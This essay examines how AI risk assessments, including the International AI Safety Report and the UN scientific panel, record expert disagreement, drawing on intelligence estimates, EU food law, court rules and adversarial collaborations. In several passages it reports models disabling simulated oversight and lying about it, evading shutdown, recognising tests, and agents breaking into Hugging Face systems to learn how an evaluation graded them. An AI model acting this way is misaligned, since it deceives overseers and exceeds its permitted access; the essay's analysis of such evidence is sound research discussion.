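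A team of more than 30 people writes the *International AI Safety Report*, and outside specialists review early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. For the 2026 edition, this panel "provided technical feedback only". The writers incorporate comments where they think it appropriate, and Yoshua Bengio has final responsibility.

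Governments approve IPCC summaries line by line, but they don't approve the Safety Report that way, so they can't bargain over its wording. But its publication doesn't show that any government or panel member accepts the contents. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full edition, lists an official from the US Department of Commerce on the panel. The 2026 edition's list of nominating countries doesn't include the United States, and readers can't tell from the list whether the change is related to the findings.

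According to a disclaimer, the 2026 edition doesn't necessarily represent the views of Bengio, any individual writer or adviser, or any government. Its senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could cause human extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to change society slowly, as earlier technologies did. Both presumably accept large parts of the text, but an outsider can't tell which parts.

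The 96 experts behind the first edition acknowledged that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", but that statement doesn't identify the questions. In the foreword to the May 2024 interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) promised to treat experts' disagreements with intellectual honesty. That version's contents page lists a section called "Differing views", but the contents pages of the two full editions don't.

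The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI for three years, and they serve as individuals. The panel's mandate is to document scientific consensus and disagreements, and to inform policy without prescribing it. The members first met in March 2026 and published their *Preliminary Report* in July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online.

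Unlike the contributors to the Safety Report, the members of the UN panel affirm its findings. They declare "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably meaning "unanimous"), and no member has to endorse every point. A reader therefore could not tell whether one member or ten rejected a particular sentence. Despite the mandate, the panel defines no calibrated terms and names no dissenting member.

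### Loss of control

The Safety Report defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The 2026 edition says that experts disagree about how likely and how severe this would be. Some consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others consider such catastrophes implausible, either because they think AI will never have the necessary capabilities or because they expect monitoring to detect and prevent dangerous behaviour.

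The assessment traces the dispute to three questions, and organises the chapter around them: what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. On capabilities, for example, it describes laboratory tests in which models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism, then made false statements about what they had done. It also reports that AI agents still failed at long tasks. This account is more useful than a bare rating of "low agreement" because a reader could change their mind about one question without changing it about the others.

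It gives no probabilities, however, so "plausible" could mean 1% or 40%. Experts' estimates can differ more than a hundredfold. To find figures, readers have to follow the notes, which cite the survey by Grace and colleagues and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*.

The notes are less helpful on the sceptics' reasons. They cite four works, none by LeCun, for the view that catastrophe is implausible. One is a survey of scepticism about AI risk co-written by Yampolskiy, who is among the most worried experts. Another is a philosophical analysis of popular arguments against existential risk. Judging by their titles, both are studies of sceptical arguments rather than sceptics making their own case.

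The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI treats loss of control differently. The panel says that the risk grows significantly as people give AI systems more freedom to act, and that current oversight can't manage it adequately. It cites laboratory cases in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. It doesn't mention the experts who consider loss of control implausible. Its examples of topics on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions include productivity, jobs and the environment, but not loss of control.

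All 40 panel members may well agree that the risk is growing, since even a tiny risk can grow. But their mandate covers disagreement among scientists in general, and their report doesn't mention that scientists disagree about this risk. A minister would have to read the Safety Report to learn that. The panel had only about three months to write and calls its report preliminary, so the next one may cover the disagreement better.

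### Jobs

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some economists expect AI to have modest effects on jobs, with little change in total employment. Others argue that wages and employment could fall significantly if AI surpasses people at nearly all tasks.

As worded, these positions don't contradict each other, because the second is conditional. An economist could expect modest effects because she doubts that AI will get that far, and still agree about what would happen if it did. The assessment attributes many of the disagreements to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all valuable work more cheaply than people, and also mentions the question of whether new kinds of work will appear. It gives figures for effects that researchers have already measured, such as a 2% fall in writing jobs on one online platform four months after ChatGPT's release, but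 none for future wages or employment.

The UN panel gives figures for AI's future economic effects, so readers can see how far apart the forecasts are. Conservative forecasts put AI's contribution to productivity at less than 1% over ten years. Intermediate ones put economic output 5% to 7% higher over the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold, while real wages fall sharply and workers' share of income drops from around 60% towards zero.

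The panel then reports a large survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters, in which the median forecast for the United States was about 1.2% a year by 2030. The main text describes this figure as AI's contribution to productivity, which would make it more than ten times the conservative forecast. But a footnote describes it as growth in productivity, which would include gains unrelated to AI, and in that case the two forecasts could be compatible.

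The same footnote reports that most of the disagreement remained when the survey's participants considered the same scenario for AI progress. The panel concludes that the debate is about how labour markets absorb AI, not whether AI advances. The Safety Report, as noted, puts more weight on how capable AI will become. Both explanations could be right, since the survey figures are for 2030 and the Safety Report describes a longer-range argument. But they suggest different research. If the panel is right, better tests of AI systems will do little to settle the economists' dispute, and studies of hiring and reorganisation inside companies will do more.

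The two groups also interpret similar evidence differently. The UN panel contrasts a relative fall in employment of about 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations with near-zero effects in Denmark, and takes this as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. The Safety Report cites national studies in both countries that found no effect on overall employment, and other studies that found losses among early-career workers. In its interpretation, the contrast may be more between age groups than between countries. Readers of one document could not have learned of the other's interpretation from a confidence rating.

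### Writing down only what people agree on

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) leaves out disagreement by design. It aims to set out "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers", and it covers technical research but not policy. The text went through several rounds of comments from a steering committee and participants at a two-day conference in May 2026. The conference had more than 100 participants from 13 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei.

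Experts who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on which research is worth doing. For example, a sceptic and a worried expert can both support better tests for models that recognise when they are being tested, even though the sceptic expects the tests to find little and the worried expert expects them to find a lot. Competitors can also agree to share some of this work, as the aircraft makers Boeing and Airbus do with safety information. A list of experiments that both sides want could do more to help resolve their dispute than another description of their positions.

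It doesn't work as a record of the dispute, though. If a research proposal is missing, a reader can't tell whether most participants rejected it, a few objected strongly, or nobody suggested it. Participants can also agree on the research without agreeing on the claims about risk that introduce it. Casper and Mindermann's text includes the warning that a major AI-assisted biological attack "may be possible within months or years". Someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both accept that wording. The text also includes the claim that scientists broadly expect powerful cyberattack capabilities to spread, but no figure for how many do. People who travel to a conference on AI safety also probably take the risks of AI more seriously than most of their colleagues do.

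### A sentence in the IPCC's style

The 2026 Safety Report summarises the dispute over loss of control in one sentence. Some experts "consider such scenarios implausible", while others think them likely enough to "merit attention due to their high potential severity". The version below illustrates the same dispute in IPCC-style wording, so that readers can judge whether it is an improvement. Its ratings are invented to show the format, and the worried side's reasons come from evidence elsewhere in the same chapter of the report.

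> *This paragraph is only an illustration and uses evidence up to December 2025.* In laboratory tests, some AI models have evaded or disabled simulated oversight (medium evidence, high agreement, high confidence). Current systems cannot work on their own for long enough to escape human control (medium evidence, high agreement, high confidence). Experts disagree about whether future systems could (limited evidence, low agreement, no confidence level). Those who think so point out that AI is completing ever longer tasks and that some models can recognise when they are being tested. Those who doubt it expect that AI will never gain the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will stop dangerous behaviour in time. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 10% that human inability to control AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

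This version is more than five times as long as the original, but it separates two claims that most experts accept from one they dispute. It also gives a date, a number and reasons on both sides. The bracketed ratings add little, because without them a reader would still know that the first two claims are fairly secure and that experts disagree about the third.

The lack of base rates is a bigger problem. Nobody has ever lost control of an AI system in this sense, so there are no past cases from which to estimate a likelihood. The IPCC's scales would suit other parts of an AI assessment better, such as fraud, cyberattacks or employment, where researchers can count what has already happened.

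Experts would find it hard to agree even on how to rate the evidence. A worried expert might count the disabled oversight mechanism as evidence of what more capable systems will do. A sceptic might reply that the model was following the experimenters' instruction to succeed at all costs. If both sat on a panel, its choice between "limited" and "medium" would depend on which of them was more persuasive, and readers would not see their disagreement in the one-word rating in brackets. Climate scientists also argue about what their models show, but they can check those models against long records of temperature and sea level.

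An assessment's evidence can also become outdated before publication. Writing of the first Safety Report ended on 5 December 2024. Before the report came out in January, OpenAI announced results for a new model, o3. In a note at the front, Bengio wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning, one that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought was out of reach. The note is a good example of an auditable change of mind because it gives a name, a date, the earlier belief and the result that overturned it.

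The second edition also became outdated quickly. It cites forecasters who gave a 50% chance that AI would score 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030 on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. In July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported a best score of 88% on the test's first three tiers. The two sets of problems may not match exactly, but AI had evidently improved much faster than the forecasters expected.

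An IPCC rating may have to last years, until the next assessment. In the illustration, the rating of "high confidence" that current systems can't work alone for long enough might be out of date within months. Such a rating would need an expiry date or a stated result that would prompt a review, such as an AI agent completing a month-long project without supervision.

There is a good case for reporting disagreement in plain prose. Prose is quick to write and revise. The Safety Report's team published an update between annual editions (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*), whereas an IPCC report takes years. Prose also avoids terms that most readers in Budescu's studies misunderstood even with the definitions in front of them. A table of ratings could also lead readers to think that a panel had weighed a mature body of research when it had only a handful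 of laboratory studies.

Prose can also explain what depends on a disagreement. The 2026 Safety Report does this particularly well when it discusses how quickly organisations will adopt AI. Some researchers point to rapid uptake in certain sectors, while others argue that organisations and regulators need years to adapt. The report explains that policies designed for fast adoption may be premature, while those that assume slow adoption may be too weak. For AI progress up to 2030, it describes four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), ranging from a stall to rapid acceleration. It doesn't give their probabilities, but it describes what could lead to each one, so readers can check the scenarios against events. For example, a stall could follow a sharp drop in investment.

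Plain prose can also report disagreement in numbers. When the same report discusses whether AI will speed up AI research, it gives the AI forecasting experts' median alongside the superforecasters' much lower one. It could have done the same for loss of control, using the 2023 survey it already cites.

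## How can dissent be written down so that both sides accept the record?

Readers of the UN panel's report can't tell which members rejected which sentences. Governments and courts have long had ways to record this. Some methods let a dissenter attach a note to a collective report, and others require opponents to work together to write or approve the account of their dispute.

### A dissenting note

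National Intelligence Estimates give the US president and senior officials the collective view of the country's intelligence agencies. Agency representatives work through a draft together, and the agency heads approve the result. An agency that can't accept a judgement may "take a footnote", adding its own view under its own name. In a 1961 estimate, for example, the agencies put the number of Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles at 10 to 25, and the head of Air Force intelligence added a note putting it at about 50. The Soviet Union had only a handful, so the dissenter was further from the truth than the majority.

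The best-known dissent had the opposite outcome. In September 2002, senators asked for an estimate of Iraq's weapons before Congress voted on authorising war. The agencies produced it in about three weeks. Most of them judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade. Their main physical evidence was Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which they thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium.

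The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) disagreed, writing that the known activities did not "add up to a compelling case" that Iraq was making a comprehensive effort to get nuclear weapons. It thought the tubes were more likely for artillery rockets, because Iraq wanted so many, had tested them in ways that suited rockets, and had made little effort to hide the purchases. It also refused to predict when Iraq would have a bomb, since it saw no evidence of a programme to build one.

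The note recorded who disagreed, about what and why, and identified a question that someone could check. UN inspectors returned to Iraq that November and examined the tubes. On 7 March 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that the inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything except rockets. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. After the war, American investigators concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and not restarted it.

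The dispute could be resolved and the evidence arrived in time, but the dissent still had little effect, partly because of where it appeared in the estimate. The key judgements opened with the majority's view and ended with INR's. INR's separate objection that reports of Iraq seeking uranium in Africa were "highly dubious" was in an annex, dozens of pages later. Few people read that far. *The Washington Post* later reported that no more than six senators had read past the summary, and a White House official said in 2003 that President Bush had not read the whole document.

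Three days after the classified estimate, the government released an unclassified paper that gave the public even less detail about the dissent. It mentioned that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but it didn't name INR or disclose that an agency had rejected the broader nuclear case.

INR's position was also weaker than it looks in hindsight. The Department of Energy, which had the government's best centrifuge experts, agreed with INR about the tubes but agreed with the majority that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. INR didn't dissent from the judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, so a senator who accepted its whole argument could still have voted for war.

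The note was much more useful to the people who investigated the failure. The classified estimate had kept what the public paper left out, so the Senate Intelligence Committee could show in 2004 what was missing.

US intelligence agencies have since found a better format for recording a divided judgement. Their August 2021 summary on the origins of COVID-19 said that four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured natural exposure with low confidence, one agency favoured a laboratory accident with moderate confidence, and analysts at three others could not choose. It attributed the split largely to how the agencies weighed intelligence reports, scientific publications and the gaps in both. The public version included each position and the number of agencies that held it, so no dissent was hidden behind a majority text. But it did not name most of the agencies, so outsiders couldn't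 judge which had the relevant expertise.

### A duty to explain a divergence

A dissenting note works inside one organisation, but separate organisations that reach different conclusions can each publish their own and ignore the other's. European food law limits this. Article 30 of Regulation 178/2002 requires the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to watch for possible conflicts between its scientific opinions and those of bodies doing similar work. When EFSA finds one, it must contact the other body, make sure both have all the relevant information, and identify the contentious issues.

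If a substantial disagreement remains and the other body is an EU agency, a European Commission scientific committee or a national authority, both sides must by law cooperate. They must either resolve the disagreement or publish a joint document that clarifies the contested scientific issues and identifies the relevant uncertainties in the data.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) published a document on each of its disagreements with two other agencies over bisphenol A, a chemical used in some plastics and can linings. In April 2023, EFSA set the safe daily intake at 0.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, a 20,000th of its previous limit. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) proposed 200 nanograms, 1,000 times as much. The European Medicines Agency also disagreed with EFSA's method.

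Much of the gap came from EFSA's choice to base its limit on an increase in a type of immune cell in mice. The two critics objected that nobody had shown that this increase leads to disease, and BfR based its own figure on reduced sperm counts in rats. The two agencies were therefore answering slightly different questions. EFSA was protecting people against an early biological change that might lead to illness, while BfR wanted a clearer link to harm. A study of whether the immune change leads to disease would bear on the dispute. In December 2024, without waiting for such a study, the European Commission banned bisphenol A from most materials that touch food, citing EFSA's opinion.

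The duty has a large gap because European law cannot oblige a global body to write a joint document. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to be. EFSA had to contact the agency, but the agency did not have to write a joint document with it.

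No such duty exists between AI assessments either. Under a rule like Article 30, the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report would have to explain to their readers why they interpret similar evidence on young workers' jobs differently. Yoshua Bengio helps lead both, which would make it easier for the two groups to contact each other.

### Opposing experts in one statement

English civil courts can require something similar of individual experts. In a dispute over a collapsed building, each party may hire an engineer. Under Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules, each engineer's duty to help the court overrides any obligation to the party who pays. Under rule 35.12, the court can order the experts to discuss the issues and then write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they disagree on and, briefly, why they disagree.

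Under the accompanying practice direction, lawyers stay out of the discussion unless the court orders otherwise or everyone agrees to let them in. The experts must also list any action that could resolve their remaining disagreements and any important issues that nobody had raised. They sign the statement within seven days of the discussion. An expert who has significantly changed an opinion must add a note explaining why, which leaves the kind of signed record that AI debates rarely produce.

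Judges take the independence of the experts' joint statement seriously. In *BDW Trading v Integral Geotechnique* (2018), an expert sent a draft to his own side's solicitors and received their comments. The judge criticised this because the statement is meant to contain the experts' own views, not their clients' negotiating positions.

The format would suit disputes over laboratory evidence about AI, such as the tests in which models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism. An entry on them in a joint statement might look like this:

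| Part of the statement | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Agreed | The models disabled the mechanism and then made false statements about it. |
| Disputed | Whether more capable models would do this in ordinary use. |
| Worried expert's reason | Ordinary training also rewards models for reaching goals, so the instruction only made an existing tendency stronger. |
| Sceptic's reason | The models did what the experimenters had told them to do. |
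| Action that could help | Repeat the tests without the phrase "at all costs", and with several milder instructions. |

The last row would turn a disagreement about how to interpret one experiment into a second experiment that both experts had already described as relevant, though it would not settle whether AI threatens humanity.

### Is the summary fair?

Courts can compel experts to cooperate. Elsewhere, someone usually has to describe a view they reject, and readers need a way to check the description. In 2011, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test, named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. Caplan was responding to the economist Paul Krugman's claim that liberals understand conservatives' views better than conservatives understand liberals' views. Caplan suggested that he join a chat room with five liberal social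 scientists and pose as a liberal. Liberal readers would question all six and vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would then try to pass as a libertarian.

The test adapts easily to written summaries. A worried expert and a sceptic each write the sceptics' case, and 20 other sceptics judge which version the worried expert wrote. If the judges can't tell the versions apart, about ten will guess correctly. Fifteen or more would do so by luck only about 2% of the time, so that score would suggest the worried expert had got something wrong. The organisers could then ask the judges which sentence revealed the author.

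Caplan was interested in whether a person understands the other side. For a written record only the text matters, so a research assistant or a language model could just as well write the winning summary. A summary can also pass because it sounds right. Sceptics about AI risk have different reasons for their views, so 20 of them might recognise a familiar argument that the sceptic being summarised doesn't hold. Asking that sceptic to approve the summary is a separate check.

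An "adversarial summary" is an account of a dispute, or of one side's case, that the opposing side has written, corrected or approved. The term is a descriptive label for a practice that has no agreed steps and no body of studies like the one on Delphi, so the evidence for it comes from individual cases.

### Two forecasts, one article

The debate about AI's future has produced one good example of a record that both sides accept. In April 2025, two widely read works made opposing predictions. The scenario *AI 2027* described AI that automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicted that AI would change society gradually, as electricity did. That November, members of both teams published a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and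 colleagues, 2025), which set out eleven points on which they agreed.

The article came out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, held to identify strongly held differences about the near future. Three of the article's participants attended, and the workshop turned up hardly any such differences. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, then wrote a first draft from conversations with the others. According to the attribution note in Asterisk, the magazine that published the article, they rewrote and edited it several times until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

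The most important step was to define "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which both sides use to mean systems that can do almost everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper, including learning and working on their own. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that strong AGI would not be normal at all if it arrived within the next decade. Much of the apparent conflict between the titles of the two original works is therefore a disagreement about whether and when strong AGI will arrive.

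Most of the eleven points give a shared statement, then each side's own view of it. Four of them show how much remained open.

| Shared statement | *AI 2027* authors | *Normal Technology* authors |
|---|---|---|
| By 2027 or 2028, AI could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks | Some of these tests are important evidence of how close automated AI research is | The tests are poor measures of real work, and people will outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |
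| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | Barely agree: their median dates are 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Don't expect it any time soon |
| Nobody has solved AI alignment, the problem of making AI act on human values | A solution is extremely important for strong AGI, because other controls will fail | Alignment helps, but so will other ways of controlling AI |
| A secret, very rapid improvement in AI would be dangerous | Automating AI research could cause one | Other bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data, could prevent it |

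Both sides also want independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, and both oppose giving current AI control over critical systems. A legislator can use these shared policy positions without deciding which side is right about 2035.

A summary of one side's position can change when both sides have to approve it. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* lists six opposing theses rejected by the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*. One was that control without alignment is "sufficient" to mitigate risk. In the joint article, Kapoor and Narayanan say only that other controls will help. Either the critics had overstated their opponents' position and the opponents corrected it, or negotiation made a bold claim milder. Readers would have to check the original essay to find out which.

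The joint article lists predictions that happen to follow from both worldviews, rather than a compromise between them. Kapoor and Narayanan had already explained in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, why a middle ground is hard to find. Much of the agreement is therefore about the next few years, before the two sets of predictions diverge.

The two sides differ in how far they commit themselves on what would change their minds. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their framework will have failed if strong AGI arrives within a decade, and that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself. The *AI 2027* side doesn't name a comparable result that would count against its view. A commenter on the article asked both sides what they could observe in the next two or three years that would most change their view.

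Parts of the agreement may no longer hold. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and his fellow forecasters have since come to expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. That is narrower than strong AGI, but *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI research is automated. If the *AI 2027* side only barely accepted "not before 2029" in 2025, they may well reject it now. The article has a date but no way for either side to withdraw from a point.

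Events have not resolved the disagreements that the two sides left open. In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, observe that AI safety researchers have largely treated this and similar incidents as a crisis for alignment. They present their position as a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity specialists. The incident was consistent with what both sides had written, since they had already agreed that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, but they disagree about which remedy matters most.

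### Agreeing for different reasons

Two sides can also accept the same conclusion while disagreeing about nearly everything that supports it. The AI developer Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models on 14 August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

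Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument for that rating into eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they probably couldn't do much harm without anyone noticing. The third is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to have gone undetected. Others are about whether monitoring and other safeguards would prevent harm.

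METR, the evaluation group, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report was far from adequate to confidently rule out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

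This difference matters more than the shared rating of "low". If the risk is low because the models are well aligned, it might stay low when Anthropic trains a more capable one, but if it is low because the models can't yet do much harm, the next generation could end the agreement. Anyone who learned only that METR and Anthropic both rated the risk as low would miss this. A heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes both the criticism and the agreement but omits the reason.

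The public can't fully check METR's reasoning. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and some of its examples are missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version therefore know roughly what worried METR, but not the specifics. By contrast, officials could read the reasons for INR's dissent in 2002, but the public hardly knew that the dissent existed.

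Anthropic also had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that its feedback led to small changes in wording and method but did not change their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but if Anthropic had vetoed it, the public might never have known of the dissent.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR got closer access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but the report also had more redactions. It discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.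 METR could still share its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so the company shows it to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that this is insufficient. She thinks the science of loss of control is too young for outsiders to rely on evaluators' private judgement, because evaluators have no settled methods to apply. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which supports her on one point, since such evidence benefits most from being read by people who disagree.

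Earlier reviews had set some good precedents. Anthropic published its first sabotage risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), together with METR's review and an internal one, so readers could see the criticism alongside the report's argument. When Anthropic revised a later report in response to comments, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. Readers can compare the two reviews to see which objections Anthropic had answered and which remained.

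### The problem of bland agreement

Critics of negotiated texts object that opponents can nearly always agree on a sentence if it is weak enough. In the joint article, for example, both sides call it "possible" that AI will master all the benchmarks they list by 2027 or 2028, which someone could accept at a probability of 10% or of 90%. They also agree that AI will be at least as important as the internet, but one side thinks it will be about that important, while the other thinks that something more important than any previous technology will follow soon after.

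The article is most informative where it gives numbers. The three median dates for strong AGI show how fragile the agreement about 2029 was. Co-authors could print each person's private probability for every shared sentence, as IPCC teams could for their confidence levels. If the answers ranged from 10% to 90%, the sentence would belong on the list of disagreements.

Dissenters can write a dissenting note without the majority's consent. Such notes may also make the main text bolder, because the majority has less reason to soften its wording when the dissenters can state their view separately. The 2002 judgement on Iraq's nuclear programme, for example, was strongly worded. Readers may ignore a note, and the simplest protection is to require every summary, press release and public version to carry the dissent next to the judgement it disputes.

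English courts make it safer for experts to be frank. Neither party can mention the experts' discussion at trial unless both parties agree, and an expert's concession doesn't bind their client unless the client accepts it. Experts also don't need their clients' permission to sign their joint statement. If the statement is evasive, a barrister can question them about it in front of a judge. Nobody has that power over experts who write a joint article about AI, although an editor could refuse to publish it until they gave a reason for each disagreement.

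If each side publishes its own estimate before the two draft a common text, readers can compare the text with those estimates. EFSA and the German institute each kept its own limit, so even a very diplomatic joint document could not have hidden the thousandfold difference between their limits. The same was true of the two groups in the 2023 dispute over existential catastrophe, whose estimates were 20% and 0.12%.

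Even a frank text may not show how to settle the dispute. Recognising this, Kapoor and colleagues ended by calling for metrics that would show early which of their two futures is coming. They said they were working on some together, which means agreeing on what to measure before either side knows the result.

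## Can opponents find the evidence that would change their minds?

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents agree in advance on questions or tests that bear on their dispute. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed this method as an alternative to the usual academic quarrel, in which the two sides publish a critique, a reply and a rejoinder, and nobody concedes anything.

Some researchers had tried adversarial collaboration before it had that name. Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had published conflicting results on whether people work harder towards goals they help to set. In 1988, they designed experiments together, with Edwin Locke as mediator. They found that much of the conflict came from the instructions. Erez's experimenters had curtly told people what goal to reach, while Latham's had explained the reasons for the goal.

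### The Linda problem and the rules that came out of it

Kahneman's best-known attempt is *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects?* (2001), which he wrote with Barbara Mellers and his opponent, Ralph Hertwig. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described a fictional woman called Linda, who sounds like a political activist, and found that most people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. She can't be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig argued that the error would disappear if researchers asked how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description. He also suspected that some people read "bank tellers and feminists" as two groups added together, as in "friends and colleagues".

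Mellers acted as arbiter, and the experiments included new wordings that Hertwig thought would remove the ambiguity. Asking for frequencies didn't eliminate the error by itself, but the error disappeared with Hertwig's wordings once the experimenters also removed the filler questions. Kahneman and Hertwig published different interpretations of these results in the same article.

The article also proposes a protocol in which each opponent says, before the first study, which results would change their mind at least a little and how they would interpret results they don't expect. The arbiter writes this down so that nobody can misremember it. The opponents accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose another, because people tend to find faults with an experiment once it gives results they don't like. The arbiter controls the data and can publish with one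 side if the other refuses to cooperate.

Everyone signs one article, in which the arbiter can describe the methods and the agreed results. Opponents who still disagree add separate discussions of a length they agreed on beforehand. The protocol therefore leaves an auditable record even when it doesn't end the dispute.

### A test that embarrassed both sides

In April 2025, *Nature* published a much larger study by the Cogitate Consortium, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts it widely. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, and locates it mainly at the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories helped design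 the experiments and committed to predictions. Other researchers then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at pictures.

Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. The second burst was mostly missing. Supporters of integrated information theory had predicted that areas at the back would stay synchronised for as long as the picture was visible. Activity there did last that long, but the researchers didn't find the lasting synchronisation.

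Neither camp gave up its theory. The dispute had become angrier after the first results came out in 2023, when more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience.

Such tests settle less than people hope, partly because every theory has to predict something about the same experiment. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from a different collaboration on consciousness, explains that a theory may need extra assumptions to yield any prediction. Its supporters then have little confidence in that prediction and lose little if it fails. Looking for a shared test can also lead researchers to a side issue. The *Nature* predictions, for instance, were about where and when brain activity occurs, which is not central to either theory's account of what consciousness is.

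Participants in adversarial collaborations mostly report modest changes of mind. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Tetlock and Clark surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 projects. About a third said they had changed their beliefs. More often, they came away with a better idea of when each side was right. One said that people rarely change their minds but "just open them a little wider". *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes and colleagues, 2025) tested three rival hypotheses about politics and stubbornness on 6,181 Americans and concluded, in the words of its subtitle, that "the answer depends on the question".

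Most of the scholars found the work harder than an ordinary project, but serious conflicts were rare. Of the 87 people Isch and colleagues contacted, nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied, so the survey can't show how often such projects collapse.

### Eleven worried experts and eleven sceptics

The 2023 dispute over existential catastrophe comes from the most thorough attempt to apply the idea to AI risk, a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project in full, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. Because no experiment could test predictions about the year 2100, the participants looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the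 risk. Most of the answers were due by 2030.

The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in an earlier forecasting tournament and had given good reasons. The organisers recruited the "concerned" group from AI safety researchers and generalists whom they expected to put the risk above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse in which world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

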